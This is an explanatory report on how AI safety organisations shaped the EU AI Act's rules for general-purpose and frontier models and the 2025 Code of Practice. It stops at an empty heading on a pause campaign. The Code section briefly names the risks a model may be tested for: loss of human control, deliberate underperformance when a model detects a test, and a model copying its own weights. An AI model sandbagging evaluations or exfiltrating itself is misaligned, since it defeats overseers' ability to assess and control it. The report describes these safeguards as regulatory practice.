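# How AI safety researchers and organisations viewed the EU AI Act's rules for frontier models

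## What do the EU's rules for the most powerful AI models require?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and applies directly in all member states. Most of the Act covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants, but Chapter V covers the general-purpose AI models that such products are built on. Article 3(63) describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all fit that description. The most capable models of the day are often called frontier models, but the Act doesn't use that term. Its closest match is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and the companies behind those models have the heaviest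 duties in Chapter V.

Much of the argument over these rules has come from people who work on AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Three organisations have been prominent. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in the United States in 2014, campaigns to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies and runs artificialintelligenceact.eu, a widely used online edition of the law. The Future Society is a nonprofit that works on AI governance in Europe and the United States. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute with roots at the University of Oxford, studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI.

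### Two tiers of duties

The duties in Chapter V fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules explains that a provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, through a download, a cloud service, an app or an API (an interface through which other software can use the model). A model used only inside the company can also count as placed on the market if the company relies on it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The legal definition excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

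Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, sets four duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. First, they must document how they trained and tested the model, including evaluation results, and give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Second, they must give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Third, they must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting the wishes of rights holders who have reserved their works. Fourth, they must publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights (the numbers that training produces) public are exempt only from the first two duties.

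These duties require documentation and disclosure, but they don't require a provider to make a dangerous model less dangerous. Only providers of models in the upper tier, those with systemic risk, must do that, and the open-source exemption doesn't apply to them.

Systemic risk, in the Act's definition, is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, one that can spread at scale through the many products built on a model. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that gave thousands of users competent help with a biological weapon would be a plain case. For models in this class, Article 55 adds four duties:

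- Model evaluation: the provider must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- Risk assessment and mitigation: the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- Incident reporting: the provider must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, together with possible corrective measures.
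- Cybersecurity: the provider must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the provider's safeguards.

Article 55 is less than a page long. It sets no numerical limit on risk, names no specific dangerous capability, and does not require providers to get official approval before releasing a model. Phrases such as "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" leave much to whoever works out the details.

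### How a model enters the upper tier

Under Article 51, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure and easy to dispute, the Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total number used in training is the model's training compute. AI safety organisations and their opponents argued about whether training compute was a sensible measure while the law was being made.

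For most large language models, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes roughly four more.

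Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the company released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

nearly four times the threshold. At that size the model passed 10^25 after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same data would come to about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below the line.

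Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice can fall due before training has finished. Along with the notice, the provider may argue that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The burden of proof lies with the provider. If its arguments are not well enough supported, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the upper tier. If a company sends no notice and the Commission finds out about the model, the Commission can still designate it as posing systemic risk.

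The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as upper-tier, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the Act created to advise the AI Office. Annex XIII lists the criteria, and a Commission question-and-answer page gives the results of capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of all upper-tier models.

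The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so when technical progress makes a change necessary, for instance when better algorithms make the same capability possible with less compute. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council (the body of national governments) can block within three months.

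### What binds and what does not

The requirements described so far are law. The Code of Practice, by contrast, is a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code sets out concrete steps for meeting the Act's brief duties. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters are meant for all providers of general-purpose AI models. Its Safety and Security chapter, which several AI safety researchers helped to write, is meant only for the few companies in the upper tier.

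Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must still meet every duty in Articles 53 and 55, and both articles require it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Commission's list of full signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

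Signing the Code brings a company only modest legal benefits. In EU product law, a company that follows a harmonised standard (a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request) enjoys a "presumption of conformity", so authorities start by assuming that it complies with whatever the standard covers. The Code carries no such presumption. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the AI Omnibus, says so explicitly and describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its assessment.

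A signatory could in principle follow the Code and still be found to have broken the Act. But the Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have judged the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It also considers a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

The Commission has also issued *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are separate from the Code but easy to confuse with it. They explain how the Commission interprets the Act, including when a model counts as general-purpose and when it belongs in the upper tier. They are a good guide to what the regulator will do, but the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

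### What the Commission can do to a provider

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, through its AI Office. Its powers range from requesting information to taking a model off the market.

Under Article 91, the Commission can send a formal request for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require or for any other information it needs to judge compliance. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and must warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

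Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The article mentions access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure, also allows access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and evaluators may be given every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would let the company monitor the evaluators' work.

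Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider take corrective measures. It can request that the provider comply with Article 53, or with Article 54, which requires companies outside the EU to appoint a representative there. It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although these are called requests, a provider that fails to comply can be fined. A provider in the upper tier can also offer its own commitments, and the Commission may then make them binding and close the matter.

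The fines are in Article 101. The Commission may impose one when a provider, intentionally or through negligence, breaks the relevant rules of the Act, fails to answer a request for information properly, ignores a measure under Article 93 or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal when

0.03 × turnover = €15 million, so turnover = €500 million.

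Any company with an annual turnover below €500 million can be fined up to €15 million. Above that threshold, the maximum is 3% of turnover, or €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures without waiting for that process, if the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. Those measures can include keeping a model off the market.

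The Commission prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office and a provider go through the provider's practices together, and to use these formal powers only where dialogue is not enough. Its page on *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the dialogues a "first tool of choice".

### When the rules apply

The rules took effect in stages:

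| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act entered into force |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained its powers to investigate, correct and fine |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The duties took effect a year before they could be enforced because the original Article 113 set different starting dates for different parts of the Act. Chapter V applied from August 2025, but without Article 101, which lets the Commission fine these providers. The enforcement powers in Articles 91 to 93 are in a different chapter, which applied only from the Act's general starting date a year later. During that year the duties were legally binding, but the Commission could not punish a company that neglected them.

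Article 111 extends the compliance deadline to 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the compute threshold, but the later deadline applies to it because it was released about a year before the cutoff.

The AI Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for systems used in areas such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose AI models.

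## What did AI safety organisations ask for while the law was being written?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and its draft had no rules for general-purpose AI models. It sorted AI systems by what they were for, so software that screens job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) criticised the draft's heavy reliance on a system's "intended purpose". OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, had no single purpose, so the high-risk rules would not have covered it. If another company had turned it into hiring software, that company would have had to make it comply, and OpenAI would have had no duties.

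### FLI's case for regulating the developer

AI safety researchers mostly liked the idea of the law. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) welcomed it in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, written on behalf of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also supported the law but wanted it to cover more, and published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August 2021. Eryk (2021), in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, listed the paper's main requests, including a complete risk assessment of each AI system instead of a classification by one use. Eryk pointed out that, under the draft, an AI that graded students would be regulated, but the same AI would not be when it made biased recommendations in teaching materials.

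Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, then added an article on "general purpose AI systems" to the Council's working text. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded with its own legal wording in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* in March 2022, and again, with a fuller argument, in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* in May 2022.

FLI wanted the Act to cover general-purpose systems by default, because software can move into new fields faster than the EU can pass laws. An image recogniser that finds skin cancer has one intended purpose, and one that also finds potholes has two. A general-purpose system has many more uses, including some that nobody planned. GPT-3, for example, learned to write simple computer programs although OpenAI had trained it to process ordinary language.

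FLI then argued that one flaw in a general-purpose system reaches every product built on it. Researchers had found an anti-Muslim bias in one such system, and the same bias could turn up in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots. FLI said that a small European company building on an American model can't fully understand the risks, and that the original developer is in a better position to foresee misuse. A single assessment by the developer would also save hundreds of customers some of the work. FLI took part of this reasoning from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, which had warned that downstream companies might find compliance technically impossible.

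FLI proposed three articles:

- Article 4a required developers to meet the draft's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, to meet its other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible", and to assess foreseeable misuse.
- Article 4b required an outside body to check the developer's documentation and quality management before the system went on sale.
- Article 4c made the original developer the responsible provider by default, though a company that adapted the system could become a provider as well.

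The point about knowledge is hard to dispute, since only the developer has the training data and the full test results. The proposed duties were less convincing, because a regulator would have struggled to enforce "the fullest extent possible" and FLI wanted the same duties for every general-purpose system, whatever its size. Its list of examples included BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that is tiny by later standards.

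### Allies with other worries

The Council's version of the law, agreed in December 2022, gave developers duties but exempted those that excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had sufficient reason to expect misuse. In April 2023 a group led by researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the Mozilla Foundation and elsewhere called this exemption a "dangerous loophole" that would leave smaller companies responsible for risks they could neither see nor fix (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*). More than 50 institutions and individuals signed in support, according to the AI Now Institute.

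They wrote about models that produce hate speech, repeat phone numbers and medical documents from their training data, and carry bias into hiring and credit decisions. These concerns had little to do with future catastrophes. They also wanted a definition that went well beyond chatbots and included statistical models that hospitals might adapt to predict health risks or governments might adapt to allocate welfare benefits.

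Gebru and colleagues also warned against turning evaluation into a "superficial checkbox exercise". A facial recognition system can score well on a benchmark overall but do much worse on women and racial minorities, and researchers had hardly any agreed tests for newer language models. They advised lawmakers to require broad scrutiny without writing particular benchmarks into the law.

FLI and this group agreed on who should carry the duties and on closing the loophole. But a rule based on training compute addresses FLI's concerns much better than the group's, because a model that predicts hospital admissions takes very little compute to train. The European Commission now treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, which leaves out many of the models that worried the group.

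### What the negotiators had in front of them in 2023

The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. Its Article 28b set duties for providers of "foundation models", then the usual name for large models that others build on. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, test their models with independent experts and register them in an EU database. Parliament, Council and Commission then began the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which they settle the final text of a law.

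*FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) set out FLI's demands for these talks in July. FLI wanted accredited outside auditors to approve general-purpose systems before release, because "trusting private corporations to self-police" would not protect the public. It also wanted the Council's exemption deleted. It wanted providers to check who their business customers were and what they used the model for, much as banks do, and a new, independent EU agency, the AI Office, to enforce the rules and receive information about planned releases. FLI was still pressing the Commission on enforcement in April 2026, when Uuk (2026) commented on its draft procedure in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*.

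Brakel and Uuk also tried to answer the fear that regulation would hold Europe back. They argued that investment, computing power and talent decided where AI companies grew, and that strict rules could even help. Their example was commercial aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5% a year. That is good evidence that a heavily regulated industry can grow, but airlines were already a mature business in 1998, unlike European AI companies in 2023.

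The Future Society wanted duties to increase with capability. *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, which it published on 27 September 2023, proposed three tiers. More than 400 providers of generative AI products would have the lightest duties, about 14 providers of ordinary general-purpose models would have more, and about 10 providers of the most advanced models would have the full set. A model's tier would depend on how general its capabilities were. Regulators would estimate this from training compute until someone found a better measure. Companies know their training compute in advance because it accounts for much of their costs.

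Researchers at GovAI had supplied some of the ideas behind a top tier. Markus Anderljung of GovAI and co-authors, including some at OpenAI and other AI companies, published *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023. They argued for safety standards, for registration and reporting so that governments could see what companies were building, and for enforcement powers, possibly including licences. The paper was not an official GovAI position and was not specifically about the EU.

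Bas (2023) brought this work into the trilogue in October with *RCG Position Paper*, written for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation that works on catastrophic risks. Bas defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could pose severe risks to public safety, and referred readers to Anderljung and colleagues for more detail. Nobody can apply that definition before examining the model, so Bas added a compute threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP, which only seven models exceeded at the time. Bas also opposed any exemption for open-source frontier models, because providers can do little if something goes wrong after they release a model's weights.

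### The clash over self-regulation

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and took up the idea of tiers. The European AI Forum issued the statement *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) with the German company Aleph Alpha and two others. It describes a Spanish plan that would set some transparency duties for all foundation models and further requirements for "very capable" ones. Google (2023) told the negotiators that any extra tier should depend on tested capabilities rather than compute, and that voluntary codes should settle the details.

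In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed the tiers in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, an informal paper for the other negotiators. They wrote that the risks of AI lie in its applications and not in the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document on the model's abilities, limits and test results. Nobody would face sanctions at first, though the EU could add them later if developers repeatedly broke the codes.

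The aim was to let "European players" emerge in the global race. According to The Decoder, Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate "the applications and not the technology" to compete at the top. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the change of course to pressure from the three countries' own AI companies. Whatever the motive, the worry behind it was reasonable. Compliance has fixed costs, which hurt a young company such as France's Mistral more than they hurt Google, and nobody had yet written the standards that would specify what a company had to do.

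The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied in *Protect the EU AI Act* that OpenAI's models are products because it charges for access to them, and that few other products can give people instructions for making malware or spreading pathogens. FLI added that model cards had existed since 2019 and relied on the developer's own assessment. It also argued that a voluntary code could not stop a company from leaving, as the Commission had just learned when X, formerly Twitter, left the EU's code on disinformation.

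Ghezzi, Köszegi and colleagues wrote in *A Public Statement on the EU AI Act* that self-regulation had already failed with social media and would fail again for the same reasons. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said an exemption "goes completely against the European values of protecting the public", according to a survey of the dispute by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023). The survey also found European industry divided. Mistral complained about the burden, while an alliance of small and medium-sized digital companies wanted rules for foundation models because its members would otherwise have to deal with the risks themselves.

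The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put numbers on the cost. It took Parliament's Article 28b, the strictest text under negotiation, and added up the extra work for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP:

€362,500 (internal tests) + €101,162 (external tests) + €360,000 (documentation and quality management) ≈ €0.82 million

That came to 1.34% of the roughly €61 million needed to build the model, compared with 0.22% for GPT-4. The analysis also listed the companies with models above 10^24 FLOP: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. None of them was European, so a high threshold would at first have burdened Mistral's competitors but not Mistral.

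These percentages apply best to large companies. About €41 million of the €61 million is a year's pay for half of OpenAI's staff. For a developer with a tenth of that payroll, the model would cost about €23.4 million, and the same compliance work would cost about 3.5% of that. The estimate also assumes the developer buys its chips. Renting them would lower the investment and raise the percentage further. Even so, a few per cent is a modest cost, and the three governments gave no figures of their own.

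The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding rules in two tiers, with models trained using more than 10^25 FLOP presumed to belong in the upper one. The safety organisations had won the main argument, but the rules did not require outside approval before release, which FLI had asked for since 2022.

### How well does compute measure danger?

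Training compute is a practical measure because a company can calculate it before training starts, a regulator can check it against spending on chips, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, called the Act's method possibly imperfect but "the best currently available". Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, writing at GovAI in 2024, recommended compute as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look, but advised against using it alone to decide which safety measures a model needs. The Act partly matches that advice, since a provider can contest its model's classification, but the upper-tier duties apply unless the Commission accepts the provider's case.

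Some dangerous models use far less compute than the threshold. Bas mentioned narrow systems for drug discovery, which someone could misuse to design toxic molecules, and pointed out that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given ability requires. If the compute required halves every year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 takes about 1.25 × 10^24 three years later, one-eighth of the fixed threshold.

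Another problem is that the threshold doesn't count computation done after training. Some models reason through many intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they have more time. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model of this kind, in September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B writes a trillion tokens of text and a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on them. Recital 111 of the Act counts the computation used to generate such training data, at about two operations per parameter for each token:

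2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^12 + 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The small model's training compute is less than a tenth of the threshold, although it learned from a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations. It will usually be weaker than its teacher, but it can be much stronger than is typical for its compute.

The alternatives to a compute threshold had problems too. Stanford CRFM wanted the upper tier to depend on demonstrated impact, such as the number of users or of products built on a model. Regulators would then apply the strict duties only after a model had spread, which is too late if a handful of users can do great harm with it. Google preferred to measure tested capability, which is closest to what people worry about. In 2023, however, researchers had few agreed tests, and the companies would have had considerable influence over their design. The final Act's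 combination of a compute threshold and individual designation is sensible if the Commission looks for dangerous models below the threshold.

Legal scholars have been more critical of the term "systemic risk". In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act turns uncertainty about these models into a legal category without resolving it. In *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence* (2024), the law professor Martin Ebers calls the category of general-purpose AI models inconsistent with a genuinely risk-based approach.

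Organisations had different harms in mind when they discussed systemic risk. In its 2023 paper, FLI used "systemic risks" to mean harm to society as a whole, including democracy and the rule of law. interface, a Berlin think tank, warned that rapid adoption could disrupt work, education and public debate. Frontier safety researchers were thinking of a single model helping someone build a weapon. The Act's definition is broad enough to cover all of these, which made agreement easier but left providers unsure which risks they had to test for. The Code of Practice had to specify those risks.

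### Who asked for what

| Request | Who made it | In the final Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for the original developer | Future of Life Institute; Gebru and colleagues | Yes |
| No exemption for disclaiming high-risk uses | Brakel and Uuk; Gebru and colleagues | Yes, for the duties on models |
| Broad definition that includes simpler models | Gebru and colleagues | Partly; a model must show "significant generality" |
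| Outside approval before release | Brakel and Uuk | No |
| Checks on business customers | Brakel and Uuk | No explicit duty |
| Independent EU AI Office | Brakel and Uuk; Bas | Partly; the AI Office is part of the Commission |
| Stricter tier based on compute | The Future Society; Bas | Yes, but at 10^25 FLOP and not the 10^24 that Bas proposed |
| No open-source exemption for frontier models | Bas | Yes, in the upper tier |
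| Upper tier based on impact | Stanford CRFM | Partly; the number of users is one criterion for designation |
| Codes of conduct without initial sanctions | Italy, France and Germany | No; the duties are binding, with fines from August 2026 |

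## What did Bengio, Schaake and other researchers put into the Code of Practice?

The Act left open which systemic risks a provider must test for, how thoroughly, and what should happen when a test goes badly. The AI Office gave these questions to 13 independent experts, whom it appointed as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. It selected them for expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance, according to its notice of 30 September 2024 (reprinted in IEU Monitoring, 2024). About 1,000 people from AI companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on the drafts.

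### The drafters

Working Group 1 wrote the chapters on transparency and copyright. The other three groups wrote the Safety and Security chapter.

| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2: Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald, Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; Alexander Zacherl, formerly UK AI Safety Institute |
| 3: Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal and Mila | Daniel Privitera, KIRA Center; Nitarshan Rajkumar, University of Cambridge |
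| 4: Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | Markus Anderljung, GovAI; Anka Reuel, Stanford University |

Several of them had worked on AI safety for years. Anderljung, who has served as GovAI's deputy director, led the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. Rajkumar co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Zacherl helped build its research team. Privitera was lead writer of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Schaake was a Member of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019 and then became a scholar of technology policy.

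The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The first drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The final text was due in May but came out on 10 July 2025.

Bengio, Schaake, Samwald and their six vice-chairs issued a joint statement that day, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote that the work had involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, which helps to explain how much it requires of each one.

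### What a company must do before release

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. Suppose a company that has signed the Code trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to release Heron on 1 June.

The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document that sets out when it will test its models, how much risk it will accept and who is responsible. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, so by 29 March, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. In the framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now.

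Next, the company identifies the risks. It must always assess four:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model could make it much easier to build or use such weapons.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

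The company must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which of them are systemic. For each systemic risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests Heron, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimates can be numbers or ratings such as "moderate".

The testers must work at least as hard to draw out Heron's abilities as a realistic attacker would. They must also reduce the chance that Heron deliberately underperforms because it has detected the test. Where appropriate, they get a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The Code suggests a public call of 20 business days to find these evaluators and considers at least 20 business days suitable for most evaluations. That adds up to at least eight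 weeks, so the company should start looking by about 6 April.

The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four mandatory risks, it must already have defined measurable capability tiers, including at least one that Heron has not reached. For biological weapons, the first tier might be explaining published research to a student, the second helping that student produce a known pathogen, and the third helping an expert design a new one. If Heron without safeguards reaches the second tier, the company must apply the protections set out in its framework for that tier, such as filters on questions and answers, and check whether users can get around them. It must also allow a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must not release Heron.

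This is a real commitment to stop, but the company draws the tiers itself and judges its own results.

The Code sets a clearer minimum for security. The company must protect Heron's weights against a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also guard against insiders, which the Code defines to include AI models that try to copy their own weights. It has to plan for an attack by a foreign intelligence service only if it expects one. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download.

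The company must give the AI Office a Model Report on Heron by 1 June. The report has to justify the decision to release the model, describe what would undermine that justification, and give the test results with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends a shorter version at once. A report that arrives on release day is still on time, so the AI Office may have no chance to study it before the release. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

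The company must also divide responsibility for risk among its board, executives and staff. One way to meet this commitment is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, gives companies a detailed checklist because this part of the Code most needed clarification.

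After release, the company must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline runs from the day it learns that its model was involved:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

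If hackers used Heron to break into a power company's network, for example, Heron's developer would have five days to report it. If the hackers irreversibly disrupted the grid's operation, it would have two. The developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that Heron was involved.

### What changed between the drafts

The third draft had 16 safety commitments, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), and the final text has ten. Some of the reduction came from reorganising the text. For example, outside assessment had its own commitment in the third draft and is now in an appendix, which signatories must also follow.

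The Code allows two exceptions to outside evaluation. A company can skip it if Heron is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which can be a model released before the Code existed, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think it unsafe. The company can also go ahead if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Few organisations can test models for biological weapons or loss-of-control risks, so companies could use this second exception often.

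Protection for whistleblowers became weaker. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against them, but in the final Code, non-retaliation is one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture". The drafters acknowledged gaps in the law on protecting whistleblowers and asked the AI Office to open its own whistleblowing channel.

The biggest dispute was over the list of mandatory risks. Fortune (2025) traced how the first three drafts treated threats to democracy and equality:

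| Text | Disinformation, manipulation and discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft | Companies must treat large-scale disinformation and discrimination as systemic risks |
| Second draft | Companies must treat large-scale manipulation and discrimination as systemic risks |
| Third draft | Companies may choose to assess risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination |
| Final Code | Companies must assess harmful manipulation, and must consider discrimination but decide for themselves whether it is systemic |

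In March 2025, current and former lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow the law through a code of practice. They argued that the draft confused the test for putting a model in the upper tier with the risks its provider must then assess. A model enters the tier because of its capabilities or reach, they said, and its provider must then deal with every systemic risk it poses, including risks to fundamental rights. Civil society groups also protested in a joint letter, which the digital rights organisation CDT (2025) published.

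The Act can be read to support either side. It ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas much weaker models can also discriminate. But recital 110, which helps to interpret the definition, mentions harmful bias and discrimination. Schaake welcomed the letter's suggestions on the wording, and the lawmakers got part of what they wanted. Under the final Code, a company must consider discrimination when it looks for risks, but it can stop there if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

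### Did the companies get special access?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, alleged that large technology companies had privileged access to the drafting. Shortly before the Code was published, Paul Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society made a similar charge in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). They wrote that leading US companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. They also thought the Commission had made signatures the measure of success, which allowed companies to demand a weaker Code by threatening not to sign.

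The European Commission had defended separate workshops for model providers from the beginning. Its *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explained that providers are the ones who have to follow the Code, and promised to share the minutes with all participants. That is a good reason to hold workshops, but it doesn't explain why some participants would see a late draft before others. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) was more positive about the process as a whole, calling it transparent, inclusive and a source of lessons for other governments.

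### The campaign for a pause

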